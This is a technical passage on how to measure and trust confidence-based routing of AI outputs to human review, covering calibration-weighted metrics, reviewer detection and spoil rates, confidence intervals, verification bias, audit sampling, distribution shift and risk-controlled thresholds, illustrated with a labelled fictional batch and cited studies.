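A developer who does not know how large a penalty to give a review, relative to a released error, can average over many possible penalties. *ECUASn* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) assigns a penalty of 1 to releasing an error, γ to setting an output aside, and 0 to releasing a correct output. It assumes that the user sets an output aside whenever its stated chance of error exceeds γ. The metric averages the resulting penalty over all values of γ, with weights determined by a parameter n. A low n emphasises cases where the penalty for setting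 an output aside is small compared with that for releasing an error, and the paper recommends n = 0 for high-stakes uses.

For n = 1, every value of γ has the same weight. When the number of possible answers is very large, as in free-text questions, the formula then simplifies to the error rate plus the Brier score. (The paper doesn't state this, but it follows from the formula, and the reported results agree with it.) For the fictional batch, the metric gives:

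| Score | n = 0 | n = 1 | Errors caught in 50 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.325 | 0.187 | 40 |
| A, recalibrated | 0.275 | 0.164 | 40 |
| B | 0.249 | 0.169 | 25 |

Lower values are better, so recalibrated score A does better than score B at n = 1 and worse at n = 0. Recalibration improves score A at both settings.

Estienne and colleagues regard this sensitivity to calibration as the metric's main advantage over AURC. They compared two sources of confidence for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the probability of its answer's text and the confidence it stated in words, on 455 trivia questions that they marked by hand. The AURCs were almost identical (0.025 and 0.024), but at n = 0 the new metric was 0.272 for the text probability and 0.462 for the stated confidence. That difference matters to users who act on the confidence values directly. They acknowledge that the metric may not suit users who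 find their threshold empirically and don't need interpretable values. A team with a fixed number of reviews is normally in that position.

Flores and colleagues average only over costs that somebody considers plausible. They repeat a simulation in which a highly sensitive medical test has a Brier score of 0.41 and a highly specific one has 0.14, so the specific test looks much better. But at a threshold of 5%, the sensitive test has the higher net benefit (0.17 against 0.10), and at 20% the two tests have equal net benefit. A Brier score restricted to thresholds from 5% to 20% correctly ranks the sensitive test as better, at 0.12 against 0.18. This would help a team that reviews everything above a cost-based threshold but can state that threshold only roughly.

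### Errors that are hard to repair

A reviewer may recognise that an answer is wrong but be unable to correct it. Park and colleagues account for this when ranking answers for review. Their "review value" is the chance of error multiplied by the harm and the ease of repair, then divided by the cost of the review. In their experiments, every review costs the same.

The researchers took the questions for their 720 answers from public datasets about financial reports and scientific claims. They made the 360 wrong answers by altering correct ones in five ways, and assigned each kind of error a harm and an ease of repair. The last column below comes from one run in which reviewers checked 20% of the answers in order of estimated review value.

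| Kind of error | Assumed harm | Assumed ease of repair | Harm × ease | Repairable under the paper's rules | Left unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 60 of 60 | 7% |
| Reversed direction | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 60 of 60 | 50% |
| Unsupported addition | 2 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 32 of 60 | 78% |
| Wrong conclusion | 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 of 120 | 63% |
| Distorted scope | 2 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0 of 60 | 100% |

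A wrong number counts as the least harmful kind of error, but it is reviewed before a wrong conclusion because it is easy to correct. Answers that overstate how widely a finding applies never reached a reviewer.

Averaged over 32 runs, the two ways of ordering the queue compare as follows. Lower is better in every row.

| Share remaining after 144 reviews | Ranked by chance of error | Ranked by review value |
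|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers not reviewed | 0.605 | 0.600 |
| Wrong answers not repaired | 0.881 | 0.716 |
| Harm of the wrong answers not reviewed | 0.549 | 0.668 |

The two queues have nearly the same error capture, because both are at or near the maximum, but they contain different errors. Ranking by chance of error gave reviewers about 43 repairable errors. Ranking by review value gave them about 102, but increased the harm left unreviewed by 0.119. With the assumed harm values, reviewing the most harmful errors first would have left only about 0.43 of the harm unreviewed. But it would have repaired almost nothing, because the paper's rules treat the most harmful errors as beyond repair.

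The gain in repairs depends heavily on the assumptions. Park and colleagues chose the ease-of-repair values, and the rules for which errors count as repaired also depend on the kind of error, so the queue favoured errors that were likely to count as repaired. When they raised the two ratings behind each ease-of-repair value by 0.2, the advantage of ranking by review value disappeared (0.888 against 0.881). When they instead changed the ratings at random by up to 0.3, ranking by review value still did better in 84% of trials. No human reviewer took part, so the experiment doesn't show how many errors people would repair.

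The repair measure also does not count the benefit of withholding a wrong answer. A reviewer who notices that a conclusion is wrong can often withhold it without knowing the right one. In an organisation that allows this, the last row is the better guide, and ranking by review value was the worse policy. Repairs matter more when every question must get an answer, as when someone has to complete a form.

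### Reviewers who miss errors or introduce them

Reviewers also overlook errors. The detection rate, d, is the share of reviewed errors that reviewers find and correct. If it is the same for every error, effective capture is simply d × R(m). Reviewers may also change correct outputs into wrong ones, and the spoil rate, s, is the share of reviewed correct outputs to which this happens. Subtracting the spoiled outputs gives

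net capture = d × R(m) − s × correct outputs reviewed / all errors

A study by Biro and colleagues (2025) measured how often physicians detected errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care physicians edited 18 drafts, 4 of which contained errors. The epocrates summary reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, so only 25–35% corrected it. Physicians sent 35–45% of the erroneous drafts without edits, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

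The table applies a detection rate of 30% to the fictional batch, along with an assumed spoil rate of 5%.

| | Errors reviewed | Errors fixed | Correct answers reviewed | Correct answers spoiled | Net reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A, 50 reviews | 40 | 12 | 10 | 0.5 | 11.5 |
| Score B, 50 reviews | 25 | 7.5 | 25 | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| Score A, 200 reviews | 50 | 15 | 150 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
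| Score B, 200 reviews | 75 | 22.5 | 125 | 6.25 | 16.25 |

With 50 reviews, score A's net capture is 11.5% instead of 40%. Score A still beats score B, and as long as both rates are constant, imperfect review can't change which score is better at a given budget. But it can make extra reviews harmful. With score A, going from 50 to 200 reviews fixes 3 more errors and spoils 7 more correct answers. Reviewing a group of outputs fixes more answers than it spoils only if the share of errors in the group exceeds s / (d + s), which is 14% here, and the share in score A's band 2 is 7%.

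Other studies of medical notes found much higher detection rates. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an AI draft described procedures that nobody had performed, and five of six physicians removed the passage. This was a single error, and the physician who missed it was the least experienced. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of about 88%. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. With a detection rate of 88%, reviewers using score A would fix 35 of the 40 errors in band 1 instead of 12.

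The detection rate probably also varies with the AI's confidence, since questions that are hard for the AI are often hard for people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini's answers with those of people recruited online, using questions about science, long texts, factual claims and deception. On the full test, 43.5% of people's individual answers were correct, or 49.9% by majority vote. On the questions where the AI was least confident, people's accuracy was 28.4% and the AI's was 37.7%, so replacing the AI's answers with human ones there would have lowered accuracy.

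The same study's full test gives rough estimates of both rates. The AI was right on 68.9% of the questions. On another 8.9%, the AI was wrong and the human majority was right. If the majority's answer had always replaced the AI's, people would have fixed about 29% of its errors and spoiled about 40% of its correct answers. These people didn't see the AI's answer, so the spoil rate is surely higher than it would be for reviewers who change an answer only when they find a fault. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers with explanations, their accuracy on the low-confidence questions rose to 38.3%. This assistance mainly stopped people from spoiling correct answers. Their accuracy improved by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain wasn't statistically significant.

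Differences in the detection rate can change which score is better. Suppose score A's lowest band contains mostly difficult questions, where reviewers fix 15% of the errors, and score B's contains careless slips, of which they fix 40%. Fifty reviews fix 6 errors with score A and 10 with score B, although score A still has the higher error capture.

Both rates also depend on how people do the reviewing. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) took facts that an AI system had extracted from articles, deliberately made 30% of them wrong, and asked people to check them. People who saw the three most relevant passages judged the facts about as well as those who had the full article, and did so faster. People who saw an explanation written by a language model were also fast, but less likely to detect the errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes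 an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort.

Distrust causes the opposite problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested members of the public and of the US Military Academy, who made an identification and then received AI advice. In both groups, people more often rejected correct advice that contradicted them than followed incorrect advice. A review process that only encourages suspicion may therefore raise the spoil rate along with the detection rate.

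A team can measure its own rates by adding outputs it already knows are right or wrong to the review queue, much as Biro et al. and Irons et al. did. The planted errors should resemble real ones in kind and difficulty, and include enough serious errors to measure their detection rate separately. If reviewers fix 80% of wrong dates but only 20% of wrong doses, a single average would overstate how much harm the reviews prevent.

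## How far can a measured capture rate be trusted on new outputs?

A capture rate comes from one test set. The rate on next month's outputs will differ somewhat by chance, even if neither the system nor its users change. Capture is a share of the errors, so how much the rate can differ depends on the number of errors in the test set. The fictional batch has 1,000 answers but only 100 errors and 10 serious errors. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals, a standard range for a proportion that also works with small counts.

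| With 50 reviews | Caught | Capture | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors, score A | 40 of 100 | 40% | 31–50% |
| All errors, score B | 25 of 100 | 25% | 18–34% |
| Serious errors, score A | 2 of 10 | 20% | 6–51% |
| Serious errors, score B | 5 of 10 | 50% | 24–76% |

The textbook interval, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would run from −5% to 45% for a score that caught 2 of 10 serious errors. Even if a score caught all 10, the lower limit of its Wilson interval would be only 72%. Gulati and Wunder use Wilson intervals because one of their test sets has only 80 errors among 1,319 answers. The probe caught 39 of these errors, so its interval is about 38% to 60%.

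Narrower intervals require many more labels. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) discusses the same problem in lawsuits, where lawyers have to find a required share of the relevant documents. Estimating that share to within 5 percentage points takes a random sample containing about 385 relevant documents, which means sampling 38,500 documents if 1% are relevant. In the fictional batch, where 1% of the answers contain serious errors, a team would also need to check about 38,500 answers to measure serious-error capture with the same precision. For all errors, it would need to check about 3,850.

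### Comparing two scores on the same outputs

The intervals for scores A and B overlap, but score A could still be clearly better. Both scores rank the same answers, so errors that both catch or both miss don't affect the difference between their capture rates. Suppose that out of 100 errors, both scores catch 20, only A catches another 20, and only B catches 5. A's lead is 15 points, with an interval from about 6 to 24. If the two reviewed sets had no errors in common, the interval for the same lead would run from about −1 to 31.

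A paired bootstrap accounts for this overlap. Gulati and Wunder draw a new test set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, so some answers appear several times and others not at all. They rank the drawn answers by each score, apply the same budget to both rankings and record the difference in capture. They repeat this 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. Every draw contains the same number of errors as the original test set, so the interval doesn't reflect changes in the error rate.

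Score B catches 5 serious errors and score A catches 2, but this lead is much weaker evidence. The difference could come from just three errors that B catches and A misses. If the scores were equally good, a three-to-none split in either direction would occur one time in four.

Each bootstrap draw also needs the tie rule at the budget cutoff. Averaging over all possible selections gives a stable figure for comparing scores, but reviewers make only one selection. With 80 reviews and score B, the 30 answers they draw from band 2 contain 10 errors on average but could easily contain 6 or 14. In Gulati and Wunder's data, at most two answers were tied at the 5% cutoff, so the rule hardly mattered.

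These intervals account only for the uncertainty from which answers were in the test set. Gulati and Wunder kept the trained probe fixed, and training it on other examples would have given somewhat different scores. They also used one set of generated answers, although rerunning a model with the same settings reproduced the text exactly only about 47% of the time. If a team tries ten scores and keeps the one with the highest capture, part of that score's lead is probably luck, and the team needs new labelled answers to find out how good it is.

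### Errors that nobody looks for

In daily use, people label only the outputs they review. With score A, reviewers find 40 errors among the 50 answers they check, and the team has no record of any others. If users then report another 5, capture appears to be 40 out of 45, or 89%, when it is really 40%.

Researchers call this verification bias. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) derives what such labels can establish alone. The 950 unreviewed answers could all be right or all be wrong, so the batch's accuracy could be anywhere from 1% to 96%, and capture anywhere from 4% to 100%.

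The bias also favours whichever score the team already uses. Suppose the team uses score A and tests a possible replacement, score B, on its past reviews. Score A caught all 40 known errors, so its capture rate appears to be 100%. If score B would have caught 20 of them, its capture rate appears to be 50%, but the records don't include the errors that only score B would have caught.

The remedy is to check a random sample of the unreviewed outputs. Suppose the team samples 200 of the 950 and finds 12 errors, or 6%. It can then estimate the missed errors and the capture:

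missed errors ≈ 950 × 12 / 200 = 57

capture ≈ 40 / (40 + 57) = 41%

The 95% interval for the sample's error rate is 3.5% to 10.2%, which means 33 to 97 missed errors and a capture rate between 29% and 55%. This interval is slightly too wide because the sample covers a fifth of the unreviewed answers. If the people checking the sample catch only 80% of its errors, the 12 they found imply that it contains about 15, and the estimate of missed errors rises from 57 to 71.

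Checking 200 extra answers takes four times as long as the 50 ordinary reviews. The team could instead use 5 of every 50 reviews for randomly chosen answers and combine the results from 40 batches to reach 200. With score A, the team would then catch about 4 fewer errors per batch, and an average over 40 batches might not show a recent change.

A sample of 200 is also too small to estimate serious errors reliably. Score A leaves 8 of them unreviewed, and the sample has a 15% chance of containing none. A team that found none could still have missed as many as 18.

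### Using confidence to choose the audit sample

Choi and colleagues use confidence to make random audits more precise. They sort outputs into groups by confidence, check a random sample from each group and weight each group's accuracy by its share of all outputs. The confidence values don't have to be calibrated, because the method uses them only to group outputs.

One test estimated the accuracy of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions by grouping them by confidence and labeling some from each group. Of the 8,000 answers, 80.5% were correct. With 200 labels, the estimate's typical error was 4.56 percentage points when every group got the same number of labels and 2.46 when each got a number proportional to its size. A plain random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points. Grouping by confidence therefore helped a little with proportional allocation, but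 equal allocation was much worse than ignoring confidence because it put most of the labels in a few small groups.

Sampling each band separately can help more when the error rate varies a lot among unreviewed outputs. With score B, the unreviewed bands have error rates of 33%, 7% and 1%. A plain random sample of 200 outputs gives an estimate of the missed errors that is typically off by about 16. Dividing the same 200 among the bands in the best way reduces this to about 12. With score A, the three rates are between 6% and 7%, so sampling by band gains almost nothing.

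An earlier method gives each output its own probability of being checked. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) used language models to label texts for politeness, stance and political bias, and had people check the labels more often when the model was less confident. Each checked text is weighted by the inverse of its probability of being checked, so a text with a 10% chance counts as ten. This reduced the number of human labels needed by more than 25% in each of the three settings. Weighting works only if every output has some chance of being checked, so it cannot correct for an ordinary review cutoff, where outputs above the cutoff are never checked.

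A second language model could check far more outputs than people can, but it makes mistakes too, so people have to label some outputs to measure how often it accepts right and wrong answers. Choi and colleagues found that this approach took more human labels than random auditing in 50 of 56 model pairings on the multiple-choice test, and in every pairing on a harder test with images. On the harder test, GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of the correct answers but also 40% of the wrong ones.

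Choi and colleagues simulated their audits on benchmarks with known answers, and they estimated overall accuracy rather than capture.

### The discarded pile in legal review

Lawyers face the same question when they stop reading partway through documents that software has ranked for a lawsuit. Some early reviews checked *elusion*, which Yang and colleagues define as the proportion of relevant documents in the unreviewed pile. The equivalent figure for score A's 950 unreviewed answers is 6.3%.

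A sample of 2,399 documents estimates elusion to within 2 percentage points, and Yang and colleagues describe the field's "odd fixation" on this sample size. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes vendors for advertising such margins of error when they mean only that they drew a random sample of about 2,400.

Elusion can be low even when capture isn't high. Suppose 10,000 of a million documents are relevant, and lawyers read 50,000 and find 7,000 of the relevant ones. The 3,000 they missed are only 0.3% of the unread documents but 30% of the relevant ones. A sample of 2,399 unread documents would contain about 8 relevant ones, and the interval for the share of relevant documents the lawyers found would run from 53% to 81%. A team whose AI system rarely makes serious errors should likewise convert the error rate it finds in unreviewed outputs into a number of missed errors.

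Yang and colleagues also estimate the share found without a random sample, by adding up the software's own probabilities. For AI outputs, the equivalent estimate is

capture ≈ sum of (1 − confidence) over reviewed outputs / sum of (1 − confidence) over all outputs

Score B's values give an estimate of 25 / 100, or 25%, which matches the true figure. Score A's give 20 / 175, or 11%, when the true figure is 40%. In Yang and colleagues' tests, stopping rules based on this estimate came close to a range of targets. But the rules depend on calibration, which a team can't confirm without checking some high-confidence outputs.

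### When the outputs change

A capture rate can fall even if the score still separates right and wrong answers equally well. Suppose a harder batch of 1,000 answers has 200 errors instead of 100. Score A still puts 40% of the errors and about 1% of the correct answers in its lowest-confidence band, so its AUROC is unchanged. That band now contains 80 errors and 9 correct answers. Fifty reviews catch 45 errors, but capture drops from 40% to 22.5%, and 155 errors go out unreviewed instead of 60. Review precision rises from 80% to 90%, so reviewers may think the system is working better.

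The score itself can also get worse, especially if a developer trained it on labelled outputs. Gulati and Wunder's probe beat the judge when trained and tested on the same kind of problem, but did much worse when trained on one set of mathematics problems and tested on the other. The table gives AUROC.

| Model | Tested on | Judge | Probe trained on the same set | Probe trained on the other set |
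|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | GSM8K | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.808 |
| Gemma 3 | MATH | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.808 |
| Qwen2.5 | GSM8K | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.819 |
| Qwen2.5 | MATH | 0.848 | 0.888 | 0.763 |
| Llama 3.1 | GSM8K | 0.697 | 0.813 | 0.757 |
| Llama 3.1 | MATH | 0.696 | 0.865 | 0.595 |

The probe's AUROC fell in all six cases, and in five it dropped below the judge's. The largest drop, 0.270, lowers capture by about 14 percentage points when averaged over all review budgets. Gulati and Wunder report only AUROC for these tests, so the loss in capture at a 5% budget could be larger or smaller than that average.

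The models faced different problems on MATH, but they also ran at lower numerical precision and could write replies twice as long, so the experiment can't show which change made the results worse. This may not matter much to a review team, since a new version of a system often changes several things at once.

Gulati and Wunder also tried to make the probe rely less on superficial features such as an answer's length and digit count. On MATH, the modified probe lost even more, and with Llama 3.1 its AUROC fell to 0.448, worse than guessing. A detector using only these superficial features never lost more than 0.030, but it was usually worse than the judge. Gulati and Wunder recommend checking a trained score on labelled outputs from the new setting, and using the judge if there are none.

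Sometimes a change in the inputs causes too many errors for any confidence score to help. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) trained a small language model to find names in financial text. On familiar text, 34.3% of sentences contained an error, but among the 40% of sentences with the highest confidence, fewer than 2% did. On the least familiar text, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and no score could identify a usefully large group of error-free sentences. At that error rate, reviewing 5% of the sentences can capture at most 5.3% of the faulty ones, while random selection captures 5% on average.

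A team that monitors only confidence may miss a change. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as which department should receive a support ticket. When the frequencies of the correct options changed, tests based on confidence did not detect it. A test that compared how often the model chose each option detected 95–99% of these changes.

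### What guarantees promise

Some methods choose a confidence threshold with a guarantee about selective risk. *When should we trust the annotation?* uses one called *selection with guaranteed risk*. The user sets a target error rate for released outputs and an acceptable chance of exceeding it. For each possible threshold, the method uses labelled outputs to calculate an upper limit on the true selective risk, adjusted for testing many thresholds. It then picks the threshold that releases the most outputs while keeping this limit below the target.

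Saeed and colleagues use a variant that tests thresholds from strictest to loosest and stops at the first failure. Applied to score B with 95% confidence, it gives these limits:

| Answers released | Wrong in the test set | Selective risk | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band 4 | 5 of 500 | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Bands 3 and 4 | 25 of 800 | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| Bands 2, 3 and 4 | 75 of 950 | 7.9% | 9.5% |

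For a target of 5%, the method releases bands 3 and 4, which leaves 200 answers to review. For a target of 4%, it releases only band 4, which leaves 500. With score A, even the top band has an error rate of 6%, so either target would mean reviewing all 1,000. A guarantee on selective risk therefore doesn't fix the number of reviews. A team with time for only 50 reviews can instead calculate what error rate it can guarantee among the released answers. With score A, it can guarantee a rate below about 8%.

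These guarantees assume that the labelled outputs and the new ones are exchangeable, which means roughly that both come from the same source and their order doesn't matter. Saeed and colleagues tested what happens when this isn't true. They set thresholds for a 10% error rate and applied them to nine kinds of changed data, such as unfamiliar topics or reworded options. They did this for two Qwen3 models, with three training runs each, and used two confidence scores. One was the highest probability the model gave to any option, and the other came from a small model that predicts errors from several signals, including the number of options.

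| Model size | Confidence score | AURC | Target exceeded | Average selective risk | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | Highest probability | 0.229 | 15 of 27 tests | 16.0% | 43% |
| 0.6 billion parameters | Learned | 0.228 | 5 of 27 tests | 6.4% | 38% |
| 4 billion parameters | Highest probability | 0.090 | 5 of 27 tests | 7.7% | 56% |
| 4 billion parameters | Learned | 0.096 | 3 of 27 tests | 4.8% | 56% |

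With the smaller model, the two scores had almost the same AURC, yet one exceeded the target three times as often as the other. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a single threshold on the highest probability doesn't carry over between tasks with very different numbers of options. A team that reviews a fixed share of each task's outputs would avoid this problem.

Stricter targets led to the opposite failure. With a target error rate of 5%, thresholds set only on familiar data released an average of between 0% and 1.4% of the changed outputs. There were so few labelled outputs above each threshold that the method could certify a 5% limit only where the observed error rate was below about 2–3%.

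Conformal risk control, a related family of methods, limits an average loss. In its basic form the average covers all outputs, so it can limit generalized risk (unreviewed errors as a share of all outputs) but not selective risk. Saeed and colleagues show that this distinction can matter a lot. They used a standard conformal method that limits how often the correct option is missing from a set of candidates, with a target of 10%. When the models answered only if the set contained a single option, 24.5% of the smaller model's answers and 12.1% of the larger model's were wrong.

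*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) adapts the approach to language models that may decline to answer. For two of the three models reported, a threshold set on one multiple-choice test released no answers on another. Thresholds moved between two sets of trivia questions also released nothing, even with labelled examples added from the new set. Releasing nothing satisfies the guarantee, but reviewers would have to check every answer.

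Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, add a minimum coverage to the guarantee, which limits the number of reviews. Their method either finds a threshold that meets both the error target and the minimum coverage, or reports that it can't. They assume that the mix of inputs may change but the chance of an error on any given input stays the same. Halving the gap between the required coverage and the highest coverage possible at the error target roughly quadruples the number of labels needed.

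Given the exact change in the mix, the method certified 583 of 1,024 simulated settings, all correctly. When it had to estimate the change from data, as a real team would, it certified only 8. Liu and colleagues also tried to transfer a threshold from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories. The method did not certify one, and their later analysis suggested that no threshold would have met both requirements.
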